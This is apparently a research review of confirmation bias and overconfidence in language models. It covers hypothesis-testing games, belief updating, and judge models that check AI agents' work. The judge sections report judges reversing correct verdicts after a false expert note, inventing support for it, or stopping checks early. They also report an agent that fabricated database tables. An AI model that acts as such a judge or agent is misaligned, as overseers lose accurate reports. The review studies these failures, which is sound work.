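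In the debates between different models, however, the three dedicated reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, QwQ-32B and o3-mini) had the highest average opening bets. Their averages ranged from 77.5% to 79.1%, compared with 75% for the next model. Prasad and Nguyen report no correlation between overconfidence and type of model across their experiments. With only ten models, the pattern could be chance, but there is no sign that reasoning made the models less confident.

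On Ishii and colleagues' questions, having the models write a brief thought before the facts had little effect on the calibration of their stated confidence in those facts. Calibration error rose by one to two points for two GPT-4.1 models and fell by one to two points for Llama and Phi-4.

The difference may be whether further reasoning can turn up evidence against the current answer. Finding another timetable shows that the earlier list was incomplete, and working through a calculation replaces a guess with a result. But a debater writes another speech to support its own side, and a model that has learned the wrong year is unlikely to correct it by writing another sentence. This explanation would also fit He and colleagues' finding that entrenchment was worse on questions of opinion than on forecasts. It remains a conjecture, because none of these experiments varied both the length of reasoning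 and the type of task.

### Why training may reward a confident guess

Language models can give confident answers when they don't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The different dates show that the model was uncertain, but a user who saw only one reply would have had no sign of this.

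They argue that the usual way of grading models encourages such guesses. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right can expect p points from answering and 0 from abstaining, so guessing is better whenever p is above 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. If developers train and select models to do well on these tests, they will tend to favour models that guess.

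Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. The expected score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty for a mistake is 9 points, so a model that is 80% confident can expect to lose one point by answering and should abstain. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula).

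The argument explains why a model might answer instead of abstaining, but less clearly why it would say that it is 83% sure. A test that grades only the answer gives a model no reason either to state its confidence accurately or to exaggerate it. The argument also doesn't explain why confidence rises over a debate. Prasad and Nguyen cite earlier findings that models' answer probabilities are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text and become less so after training on human preferences. This also suggests that later training contributes to overconfidence, though rewarding answers that people prefer is different from grading them right or wrong.

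Giving a model access to search doesn't remove the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe. If the search finds nothing useful, a guess still has a higher expected score than saying so.

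## Seeking and accepting contrary evidence

A model that can run searches or tests may run only those it expects to support its current answer. It may also come across contrary evidence and fail to change its answer. Two experiments from 2026 test these failures separately, one by letting the model decide what evidence to collect and the other by giving it evidence one fact at a time.

### Wason's number game

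In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. People tended to guess something narrower, such as even numbers rising by two, and to test their guess with sets like 8, 10, 12, which fit both rules. Only six announced the right rule on their first attempt, though 21 eventually found it.

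*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the game for language models. The model is given three whole numbers that fit a hidden rule and guesses the rule. It then proposes a new set, is told whether that set fits, and guesses again. This goes on for 45 turns. Nobody tells the model whether its guesses about the rule are right.

In one of the paper's sample games, the hidden rule is that all three numbers are even, and the starting set is 12, −36, −36. The model guesses that the second and third numbers must be equal. It tests 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, gets "yes" both times, and keeps its guess. It could continue this way for all 45 turns, because any even numbers it tries will fit the hidden rule.

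In a second sample game, the model starts with the same numbers and the same guess but tests 2, 4, 6, whose last two numbers differ. The set fits the hidden rule, so the guess must be wrong. The model now guesses that all the numbers are even and tests 2, 4, 5, which doesn't fit. This test could have refuted the new guess but supported it instead, so a model can look for contrary evidence and not find any.

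Jhaveri and colleagues call a test compatible if the proposed numbers fit the model's current guess, and incompatible if they don't. Over all the games a model plays, they calculate:

I:C = number of incompatible tests / number of compatible tests

The ratios cover only the tests before the model's first correct guess, or all 45 if it never guesses correctly. A ratio of 1 means that half the tests were incompatible, and 0.14 means about one in eight were. In Wason's study, people who got the rule right the first time averaged 1.79, and those who got it wrong averaged 0.24.

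Calculating the ratio requires knowing the model's current hypothesis. The researchers use the rule the model has just stated, which another model translates into a short program that checks the next test. When they had Qwen3-8B state its rule ten more times from the same point in the game, about 82% of the new answers agreed with the original.

### Testing guesses and finding the rule

Each model played 80 games. The paper counts eleven models, but only eight are distinct, because three Qwen3 models are counted twice, with thinking mode off and on. The table gives the ratio under the ordinary instructions, then the success rate under those instructions and under two prompts designed to reduce confirmation bias.

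| Model | Ratio | Success, ordinary instructions | Success, Think-in-Opposites | Success, Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thinking off** | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.72 | 23% | 29% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.50 | 33% | 36% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.37 | 21% | 38% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 11% | 16% | 14% |
| **Thinking on** | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 21% | 36% | 40% |
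| Qwen3-14B | 0.19 | 34% | 48% | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.14 | 41% | 61% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.32 | 35% | 46% | 50% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.36 | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 73% | 78% | 78% |

Every model ran more compatible tests than incompatible ones. GPT-4o won only nine games, all with its first guess, so none of its tests led it to a rule it hadn't already thought of. The success rates are somewhat generous, because a game counts as a win if any of the model's guesses is right, even if the model drops that rule on the next turn.

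Jhaveri and colleagues found that, across models and prompts, higher ratios went with higher success both with thinking on and with it off, though the link was stronger with thinking on. Incompatible tests may have helped the models win, but the way the ratio is calculated could also produce some of this pattern. A lost game adds 45 tests to the count, while a won game usually adds around ten. If models that are stuck keep running compatible tests, losing will lower the ratio. QwQ-32B had a ratio of 0.66 in the games it won and 0.31 in those it lost, which fits either explanation. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B had slightly lower ratios in the games they won than in those they lost.

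The link might also arise because some models happen to favour the kinds of rule that the game uses. To check this, the researchers gave three Qwen3 models a list of 12 possible rules and told them that all were equally likely. A modest positive correlation (0.34) remained. But when a prompt raised Qwen3-14B's ratio from 0.87 to 1.91 in this setup, its success rate stayed at 79%. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that this version of the game was too easy for better testing to matter much.

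### Prompts borrowed from studies of people

Both prompts in the table come from experiments that helped people with Wason's task. Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick one feature of the example and test numbers that have the opposite feature. If those numbers still fit the hidden rule, the feature is probably irrelevant.

Dual-Goal turns the task into a search for two rules. Sets that fit the hidden rule are called DAX and all others MED, and the model has to describe both kinds. After each test, the model is told "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". To a person, "MED" may feel less like a failure than "no", because it is also a positive example of the other rule. It is unclear whether anything similar happens in a language model.

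Jhaveri and colleagues report that the prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%. These figures cover only the six models with thinking on, and the 56% averages the two prompts (57% for Dual-Goal and 55% for Think-in-Opposites). The five models with thinking off averaged 19% without either prompt, 25% with Think-in-Opposites and 13% with Dual-Goal. Over all eleven rows, average success rose from about 32% to 39%.

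Dual-Goal lowered success most for Qwen3-32B with thinking off, from 33% to 10%. Some of this drop came before any testing, as the model's first guess was right in 23% of games under the ordinary instructions but in 10% when it had to write two rules. It then won no further games through testing, even though its ratio hardly changed. The unfamiliar format may have been too much for a model answering in about 15 tokens.

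The type of rule also mattered. The paper gives results by category for the models with thinking on, though these are only a rough guide because they add up to slightly fewer wins than the overall results. With Dual-Goal, average success rose from about 14% to 72% on rules about positive and negative numbers, but fell from about 65% to 57% on rules about number properties, such as "all prime" or "all cubes". Average success on number properties fell even though all six models ran a higher ratio of incompatible to compatible tests. QwQ-32B's ratio rose from 0.93 to 1.53, while its success fell from 76% to 52%.

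### When a compatible test can refute a guess

Klayman and Ha's 1987 objection to Wason's interpretation may help explain the results on number properties. They pointed out that a test someone expects to pass can still fail. Suppose the guess is "all odd" and the hidden rule is "all end with 1". The numbers 3, 5, 7 fit the guess but not the rule, so this compatible test refutes the guess. An incompatible test such as 2, 4, 6 can't refute it, because numbers that break the guess also break the narrower rule.

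The two kinds of test switch roles when the guess is narrower than the rule. If the guess is "all prime" and the rule is "contains a prime", every compatible test will get a "yes", so the model has to include a number that isn't prime to find out that its guess is wrong.

Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the objection and say that their hidden rules are generally broad. But every starting set in their game fits four rules, and each of the four is used in turn as the hidden rule. For the numbers 97, 67, 37, the hidden rule could be "all prime", "contains a prime", "all positive" or "non-increasing". If it is "all prime", a model that first guesses "all positive" has guessed too broadly, and testing 4, 6, 8 would immediately show this. The ratio would still count that test towards confirmation bias.

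*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) introduces a game that mostly avoids the problem. The player sees three words, such as the names of three vertebrates when the hidden category is "animal", so its first guess is likely to be too narrow. It can discover this only by testing something outside the guess. The researchers ran 100 games with each of 12 models, with up to 20 turns per game, and recorded the share of tests that the player expected to confirm its guess.

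Models that relied more on confirming tests won fewer games, with a correlation of −0.78 across the 12 models. Each model also judged its own games, in separate calls, and sometimes gave wrong feedback, but these errors had no clear effect on whether the player won. Confirming tests usually couldn't refute the guess in these games, so the correlation is better evidence than the number game results that one-sided testing makes models lose games. It doesn't show that confirming tests are a poor choice when nobody knows whether the guess is too broad or too narrow.

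### Training the habit into a model

If a prompt improves how a model tests its guesses, developers might be able to train the model to do the same without the prompt. Jhaveri and colleagues had Qwen3 models play 1,600 games with Think-in-Opposites, kept every turn in which a model chose a test, and trained models to produce the same replies under the ordinary instructions. The later evaluation used different hidden rules from those in training.

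Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 41% to 64% after training on its own games, and its ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.33. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 21% to 35% when trained the same way, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance. Training it on the larger model's Think-in-Opposites games raised its success rate to 59%. Training it on games the larger model played without that prompt raised its success rate to 44%, with only a small, non-significant rise in the ratio, so part of the benefit came from copying a better player rather than from running more incompatible tests.

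The researchers then tried the trained models on the Blicket test, which psychologists developed to study how children reason about causes. Some of the objects in a room are "blickets", and a machine switches on depending on which objects are on it. The player tries different combinations to work out which objects are blickets and whether the machine needs at least one of them, all of them or exactly one.

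They also gave the models difficult competition math problems. After each wrong answer, they told the model it was wrong and let it try again, up to five times. The table shows the results for models trained on their own Think-in-Opposites games.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, before and after | Qwen3-32B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Blicket test | 32%, 34% | 57%, 77% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics | 33%, 60% | 73%, 80% |
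| Beyond AIME mathematics | 30%, 40% | 52%, 54% |

Only the larger model improved significantly on the Blicket test, and only the smaller one did on mathematics. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-32B had less room to improve in mathematics because it already solved most of the AIME problems. That explanation is less convincing for Beyond AIME, where the model started at 52%.

The mathematics results are also only loosely connected to confirmation bias. The models didn't have to look for evidence against their answers, because they were told when an answer was wrong. The training games contained tens of thousands of turns in which a model tried something different after feedback. A model could learn from these games to vary its attempts, which would help when it has several tries at a problem, without getting better at questioning its beliefs.

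On the Blicket test, prompting worked better than training. The untrained Qwen3-32B solved 86% of the puzzles when given the Think-in-Opposites prompt, adapted to the new game. Prompting improved the results of models with thinking on by nine percentage points on average, but made almost no difference to those with thinking off.

### Updating on facts about a Zibber

Good tests are of little use if a model ignores the results. *DERELAB*, by Jayanta Sadhu and colleagues, supplies the evidence and measures how models respond to it. A model is given general rules and facts about invented things, so it can't rely on what it learned in training. For example, it might be told that tools are generally made of titanium and that a Zibber is a tool. Asked whether this supports the claim that the Zibber is made of titanium, the model should answer "yes". If it is then told that the Zibber is an exception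 to the rule, it should answer "no".

A program generates the conversations and works out the correct answer after each new fact (called an update). The main set contains 900 conversations and 18,390 questions. About 61% of the questions use chains of general rules like the one above, which the paper calls default reasoning. The rest use inheritance, where a property passes from a category to its members unless something blocks it.

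To measure confirmation bias, the researchers look at updates that arrive when the model's last answer was "yes". Some of these support the claim and others defeat it. The bias gap is:

Bias gap = accuracy on supporting updates − accuracy on defeating updates

GPT-5.1 had the largest gap. In default reasoning, it answered correctly after 97.0% of supporting updates but only 3.5% of defeating ones, a gap of 0.935. The gap was statistically significant in 17 of the 19 tests, though one of the 17 was a gap of just 0.008, for Qwen3-32B with thinking on. The other 16 ranged from 0.082 to 0.935. (There were 20 combinations of model and type of problem, but GPT-5-mini made no errors on supporting updates in the inheritance problems, so one of the statistics was undefined.)

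A large gap may reflect a habit of saying "yes" rather than unfair weighing of evidence. A model that always answered "yes" would have a gap of 1 without considering the evidence. Cases where the model first said "no" and then learned something in the claim's favour would help to separate this habit from attachment to an earlier answer, but the researchers excluded them. Still, GPT-5.1 didn't say "yes" to everything, since it handled 71% of the defeating updates in the inheritance problems correctly.

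Other work suggests that contrary evidence usually has some effect. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, every model, on average, raised its probability for a hypothesis after supporting evidence and lowered it after refuting evidence. This needn't conflict with the bias gap, since a model can lower its probability from 90% to 60% and still answer "yes".

*DeltaLogic* (2026) reports a pattern more like the one in *DERELAB*, in which small models handle new support more easily than they handle losing it. Qwen3-1.7B revised its answer correctly every time the researchers added a supporting premise, but had more trouble when they removed or reversed one. Its accuracy was 67% on the original problems and 47% after the changes, though this comparison used only 30 problems.

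### Recognising that a fact weakens a claim

*DERELAB* tests default reasoning. After each update, the model gives a verdict on the claim and also says whether the new fact strengthened the claim, weakened it or had no effect. Several models recognised that defeating updates weakened the claim but still gave the wrong verdict. GPT-5-mini labelled 95.4% of these updates as weakening, but gave the right verdict after only 20.3% of them. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%.

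The researchers call this a "know-but-don't-output" pattern. They say that the models answered "yes" on the same turn in which they labelled the update as weakening, but the accuracy figures also count "unknown" as wrong when the correct verdict is "no". A model that moves from "yes" to "unknown" has at least partly revised its answer. GPT-5-mini may have done this quite often, since it kept its opening answer only 2% of the time in the parts of conversations where the correct answer had changed by the end. It may also have revised its answer a turn or two late. Either would be less serious than recognising contrary evidence and never revising the answer.

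### What happened when the evidence question came first

In the standard version, the model gives its verdict before it labels the new fact as strengthening or weakening the claim, so the label might depend on the verdict. To test this, the researchers reversed the order of the two questions for six models, using the same default-reasoning conversations. Each model labeled the fact first, then gave its verdict with that label in view. The instructions allowed only the answer words, so the models wrote no reasoning in either version. All six had thinking mode turned off or had no such mode.

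| Model | Bias gap, verdict first | Bias gap, label first | Defeating updates labelled correctly, verdict first | Defeating updates labelled correctly, label first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.670 | 0.816 | 80.3% | 41.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.597 | 0.840 | 0.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.224 | 0.305 | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.088 | 0.082 | 97.0% | 26.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.082 | 0.105 | 88.7% | 20.9% |
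| Gemma-4-MoE | −0.007 | 0.259 | 73.2% | 28.8% |

This directly tests separation by order. Asking about the evidence first increased the gap for five of the six models and left it almost unchanged for Gemma-4-31B. Qwen3-32B's gap rose from 0.670 to 0.816. Gemma-4-MoE's apparent lack of bias turned out to depend on the order of the questions. Five of the models also became much worse at recognising that an update weakened the claim.

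Sadhu and colleagues suggest in the main text that answering the verdict question makes a model engage with the problem, which helps it label the update. In an appendix, they also suggest that a model which has just answered "no" can infer from that answer that the update weakened the claim. The second explanation fits Gemma-4-31B, which gave the right verdict after 91% of defeating updates. It fits Qwen3-32B less well, because that model gave the right verdict after only 31% of them but labelled 80% correctly. On about half of these updates, it must have written the correct label after a wrong verdict.

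Another possible reason is that the label depends on the verdict rather than really being evidence for it. The program determines an update's effect by comparing the correct verdicts before and after it, so a model more or less has to work out the new verdict before it can label the update correctly. When asked for the label first, it has to do both steps at once and write down only the label. If it writes a wrong label such as "no effect", it then has to keep the old verdict to be consistent. The paper doesn't report how often wrong labels led to wrong verdicts, so this is a conjecture.

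Zhang and colleagues' step-by-step prompt both changed the order and gave the model more computation, so their test couldn't separate the two effects. In *DERELAB*, reversing the questions changes the order but adds no working, and it didn't help. This suggests that much of the benefit in the earlier experiment came from writing out the steps, though the tasks are too different to be sure. If so, asking a model for a one-word assessment of the evidence before its verdict probably isn't enough, because that assessment is itself a quick verdict, which the model may go on to defend.

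Order might be more useful when a model is choosing what to check. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a procedure for agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as changing files or records. Before making a change, the agent predicts what the change will achieve and lists specific ways the prediction could be wrong. It can gather new information only after that, and must then mark each suspected error as confirmed, dismissed or unresolved.

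The list of doubts is fixed in advance because a model that raises and checks doubts in one continuous process tends to raise those that look easy to settle. A fixed list also stops it from quietly dropping a doubt that turns out to be awkward. But the model that proposed the change still writes the list, so it may overlook the same problems it overlooked in the proposal.

### Why thinking mode helped in different ways

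Both experiments include Qwen3-32B with thinking mode off and on. In *DERELAB*, thinking reduced the bias gap in default reasoning from 0.670 to 0.008. Accuracy on defeating updates rose from 31% to 87%, while accuracy on supporting ones fell from 98% to 88%. In the number game, thinking raised success from 33% to 41%, but the share of incompatible tests fell from about a third to an eighth. The other two Qwen3 models also won more often with thinking on, and they too ran a smaller share of incompatible tests.

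One plausible explanation is that thinking helps a model interpret evidence but doesn't change which evidence it looks for. In *DERELAB*, the model has all the facts and can go through them again before each answer. In the number game, thinking can help it draw better conclusions from its results and come up with better rules, but reasoning about one-sided tests won't supply the missing ones. McKenzie argued that one-sided search does people little harm if they allow for it when they evaluate the results. Thinking may improve a model's evaluation enough to raise success even though its search remains one-sided.

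The ratio may also make models with thinking off look better than they are. Qwen3-32B then wrote only about seven tokens per turn, enough to state a guess or a set of numbers. Some of its incompatible tests may have been careless attempts to confirm a guess, for example a set meant to contain only primes that included 35. Thinking would remove such slips and lower the ratio, even if the model were no less willing to challenge its guess. Jhaveri and colleagues don't separate deliberate tests from accidental ones.

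Reasoning before answering doesn't always reduce the bias either. GPT-5-mini also reasons first, and its gap was almost zero in the inheritance problems but 0.668 in default reasoning, about the same as Qwen3-32B's with thinking off. So the evidence that the gap nearly disappears in default reasoning comes from one model.

Some reasoning models look for contrary evidence. In the category game, Bertolazzi and colleagues found that only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were meant to confirm its guess, and it won 75% of its games. Among models without reasoning, between 66% and 82% of tests were meant to confirm the guess, and the best of these models won 41% of its games. Two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, won only 12% and 21%. These comparisons are between different models, so the better testing may come from size or training rather than reasoning. Players also learned when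 a guess was wrong, which never happened in the number game, and this may have led the stronger models to search more widely.

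## When a judge model's verdict departs from its own evidence

In *DERELAB*, GPT-5-mini usually recognised that a new fact weakened a claim, but still gave the wrong verdict on it. The same gap can appear when a model judges somebody else's work. Developers often use judge models to decide whether an AI agent has completed a task, because people can't read all the long records agents produce. Many of these judges have tools to query a database, open files, run tests or search the web, so in principle they can base their verdicts on what they find.

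A judge's prompt often contains information besides the work being judged, such as a reviewer's comment or the result of a cheaper first check. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when this extra information is wrong.

### The same work with and without a note

The researchers used five datasets of completed agent tasks: web research, organising files, database work, command-line tasks and fixing software bugs. The four judges were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge could see everything the agent had done and use tools to inspect the result. The researchers instructed the judges to investigate before deciding whether the agent had succeeded.

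Each judge first assessed every item three times without a note, and the majority verdict counted. It then assessed the item three more times with a short note stating that an expert had already assessed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The verdict in the note was therefore wrong whenever the judge had been right. The correct verdicts came from deterministic checks supplied with the datasets, such as hidden software tests, rather than from a model.

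| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts reversed | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) |

Brown and colleagues report that the note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. That figure matches Opus's average when each dataset counts equally. Results for single datasets ranged from 3% for Sonnet on software bugs to 77% for Qwen3 on database work, though the 77% represents 36 of only 47 verdicts.

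Opus was the most accurate judge without the note, but it lost more correct verdicts than any other judge when the note was added. Sonnet lost the fewest, but it had an advantage because Sonnet 4.6 was also the agent that did the work in two of the five datasets, and models tend to favour their own output. On the other three datasets, the note reversed 21% of Sonnet's correct verdicts and 40% of Opus's.

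Some verdicts might have changed even without a note, because the judges' answers vary from run to run. Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of being right about an item on each run. The majority of three runs will be right 78% of the time, so a second set of three runs would be wrong 22% of the time. Another set of runs without the note would have shown how much of the effect was chance. But chance is a poor explanation for the cases where a judge wrote that it was deferring to the expert.

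### Three ways to reach the wrong verdict

To find out how the note had changed the judges' behaviour, the researchers took a sample of the harmful reversals. Three models (DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4.7, which was also one of the judges under study) compared each one with the same judge's assessment of the same work without the note, and voted on what had gone wrong. They chose among three failure modes:

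- Over-trust. The judge investigates properly and reaches the right conclusion, then adopts the note's verdict anyway. In one case, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. The judge counted 200 new rows, checked individual records and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success. It then failed the work because the expert had.
- Invented support. The judge makes up a fact or a requirement that justifies the note's verdict. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, then claimed that the agent had worked in a backup folder instead of the real one. The judge's own command had shown that this was the folder it was supposed to assess.
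- Stopping early. The judge searches less thoroughly and accepts the first sign that the note is right. An agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees, but made up its own tables with 12 rows. Without a note, the judge checked the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. With a note that called the work finished, it never queried them and gave a rating of 95%.

Over-trust accounted for 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's (the paper sometimes calls this judge Opus 4.6). The open-weight judges' failures were spread more evenly across the three modes.

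Over-trust, however, also includes cases where a judge interprets the same evidence more harshly. For example, an agent's answer about some films named a Wikipedia page in a footnote but didn't include the link. The judge accepted the footnote as sufficient when it hadn't seen the note, but treated it as a reason to fail the work when it had. This looks more like the biased interpretation that Nickerson describes than like obedience, because the judge may never have reached the right conclusion.

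Three people also labelled 97 of the reversals without seeing the models' labels. By majority, they attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to stopping early and 9% to invention. The voting models' labels matched theirs in 74% of cases, but the models labelled 26 reversals as invention and the people only nine. Over-trust therefore seems to be the main failure, and the models probably overcounted how often judges made things up.

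*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found a similar gap in judges that had to list the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it. On most of the claims it examined, the judge ruled against counterevidence it had written down in the same exchange. Separating the evidence from the verdict by order did not prevent this.

When a judge writes "all 200 rows are present" and then fails the work, a reader can see the contradiction. Turpin and colleagues' biased models, by contrast, gave explanations that hid the cause of their answers. Invented support is also harder to notice without repeating the checks.

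### More checking and more reversals

When judges were shown a false note, longer investigations went with fewer harmful reversals for the open-weight judges (the correlations were −0.27 for GPT-OSS and −0.12 for Qwen3) but with more for the two Claude judges (0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet).

Brown and colleagues conclude that telling these judges to look harder won't solve the problem. That may be true, but they didn't vary how long the judges investigated. The Claude judges may have taken longer over difficult items, where a note would also be more persuasive. The conflict with the note may also have lengthened the investigation. In the database example, the judge found that the records were correct, then counted them again to try to reconcile this with the expert's verdict. The correlations are also weak, since a correlation of 0.23 explains only about 5% of the variation.

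### When a judge should defer

A judge that gives weight to an expert's note isn't necessarily making a mistake. Suppose success and failure are equally likely at first, and the expert is right 90% of the time, whichever verdict is correct. A verdict of "failed" from this expert has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of failure. What the judge should do then depends on its own evidence, assuming that its mistakes are unrelated to the expert's:

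- If the judge has only a vague sign of success, with a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds are 9 to 2 in favour of failure. The chance of success is 18%, so the judge should defer.
- If the judge has counted the records and checked their contents, its evidence might have a likelihood ratio of 100. The odds are then 100 to 9 in favour of success, or 92%. The note should make the judge slightly less confident but shouldn't change its verdict.

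In the database example, the judge was 99% confident of success without the note and 70% confident of failure with it. If we take these figures at face value, the odds of success fell from 99:1 to 3:7, which implies that the judge gave the note a likelihood ratio of about 231. An expert would have to be right about 99.6% of the time to justify that ratio, and the judge had no evidence that this expert was that accurate.

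We shouldn't take the judge's 99% at face value either, because the judges were right only 70% to 76% of the time overall. If all we know about a verdict is that Opus gave it, the odds that it is right are about 3.2 to 1. A contrary verdict from an expert who is right 80% of the time, or 4 to 1, would outweigh it. Deferring to a reliable expert can therefore be a good policy on average. The judge's error is letting the note outweigh a direct check that settles the question.

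The judges' own evidence still had some influence. All four reversed a larger share of their wrong verdicts than of their correct ones, which wouldn't happen if they just copied the note. When their verdicts were wrong, they may have found evidence that supported the note, or they may have been less sure.

The experiment doesn't show how much deference harms accuracy in ordinary use. Its notes always contradicted the judge, so they were wrong about three-quarters of the time. Real reviewers are presumably right more often. A judge would do well to ignore notes this unreliable, but a single item doesn't reveal how unreliable they are.

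### What the remedies saved and what they lost

Sometimes the note led a judge to do better work. In one case, an agent had wrongly claimed that a film was on a director's published list of favourites, and the web page with the list was blocked. Without the note, the judge assumed the claim was plausible and passed the answer. With a note that called the work incomplete, the judge found an archived copy of the page and saw the film wasn't there. About a third of the helpful corrections came from new checks like this one, and 38% came from reinterpreting evidence the judge already had. In the other 29%, the judge deferred to the note, which happened to be right.

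Brown and colleagues tested four remedies on Sonnet. The first was an instruction not to defer to earlier reviews. The second was a set of guidelines drawn from the judge's past runs, with instructions to check every requirement against the finished work. The third was a second pass, without tools, that overturned a "fail" if the judge had cited no specific failure. The fourth was a checklist on which the judge had to cite an observed fact for each requirement.

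The last column below assumes 750 correct and 250 wrong verdicts before the note, which is close to Sonnet's accuracy.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts reversed | Wrong verdicts corrected | Net change in correct verdicts per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | −60 |
| Instruction | 5% | 12% | −8 |
| Guidelines | 8% | 13% | −28 |
| Second pass | 16% | 29% | −48 |
| Checklist | 16% | 19% | −73 |

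(The rates without a remedy differ from Sonnet's 11% and 33% in the main experiment.)

Brown and colleagues emphasise that the remedies that prevented most harm also removed most of the benefit. The instruction cut harmful reversals by 13 percentage points and helpful corrections by 18. But Sonnet started with three times as many correct verdicts as wrong ones, so the instruction saved about 98 correct verdicts and prevented about 45 corrections. The checklist made things worse. These results probably overstate how well the instruction and the guidelines work, because the researchers knew what kind of note the judge would face when they wrote them. If the notes had usually been right, ignoring them would have looked much worse.

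The researchers propose that a judge should credit a note only when the judge's own investigation confirms it. This rule would preserve the archived-page correction and prevent the database error. But it seems too strict when the judge can't check something, because a reliable expert's opinion is then the best evidence available.

Judge models may find it hard to weigh two sources against each other instead of relying on one. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges decided whether documents were up to date, either from the texts alone or with a record as well. With the record, they missed problems they had caught from the texts alone. When they were warned that the record might be incomplete, three of the four judges recovered most or all of these catches, but their false alarms also returned to about the level seen with the texts alone. They seem to have switched from relying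 on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing the two item by item. The study also cites a 2026 experiment in which a warning didn't reduce the overall influence of earlier scores on judges.

### Judging the steps with the answer in view

A correct final answer can influence a judge much as a note can. It usually suggests that the reasoning is sound, but it can't show that a particular step is valid. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested whether reasoning models can distinguish a correct answer from valid reasoning. They took mathematics problems with correct worked solutions and introduced a flaw while keeping the right answer. They either removed necessary information from the question or changed the solution by shuffling the steps, deleting an essential one, or replacing the argument with a circular one that merely asserted the answer.

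This produced 1,001 flawed solutions. Nine reasoning models graded the validity of their reasoning from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw. The models also solved the original problems and graded two control sets, one of valid solutions and one of solutions with wrong reasoning and wrong answers.

Every model solved at least 94.7% of the problems and caught at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers. When a flawed solution reached the right answer, OpenAI's o1 caught only 25.2% of the flaws, GPT-5 caught 51.6%, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, caught 83.4%. The models usually noticed circular arguments but were bad at noticing missing steps.

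A student had to find how many trucks a boy owned if he had 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. In a circular solution, the student wrote about invented principles and asserted that the answer was 20. GPT-6 Astra gave full marks because, according to a summary of its reasoning, the student had shown that the trucks plus twice the trucks make 60. That working was missing from the student's solution, and Astra had supplied it itself.

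A group of 195 people solved 80.8% of a set of easier problems and caught 74.5% of the flaws in solutions with correct answers. They also faulted 17% of the valid solutions, while no model faulted more than 9.5%, and this may explain part of their apparent advantage. People were close to chance on missing steps, where it is debatable whether a solution is invalid or just brief. One such solution skipped the line 40 − 15 = 25 but gave the correct result. DeepSeek-R1 identified the missing line but still accepted the solution, as some teachers would.

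To test whether the correct answer was causing the errors, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open-weight models had accepted. They raised the final answer by one and recorded the activations at the answer's position. They then had each model grade the original solution with these activations in place of the original ones. Between 52% and 86% of the verdicts changed to "incorrect", about as many as when the researchers changed the answer in the text.

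The verdicts clearly depended on the answer, but it is less clear that a correct answer had stopped the models from noticing the flaws, because a wrong answer is a good reason to reject a solution. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-OSS-20B rejects a circular solution after the change because a coefficient is wrong, but still doesn't object to the circular argument. A more direct test would be to remove the final answer and ask only about the steps.

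There is some evidence that the models had information they didn't use. GPT-OSS-20B rejected only 23% of the solutions with shuffled steps, while a probe of its activations identified 84% of them as invalid. But the probe may have detected just the unusual order, which the model didn't have to treat as a flaw.

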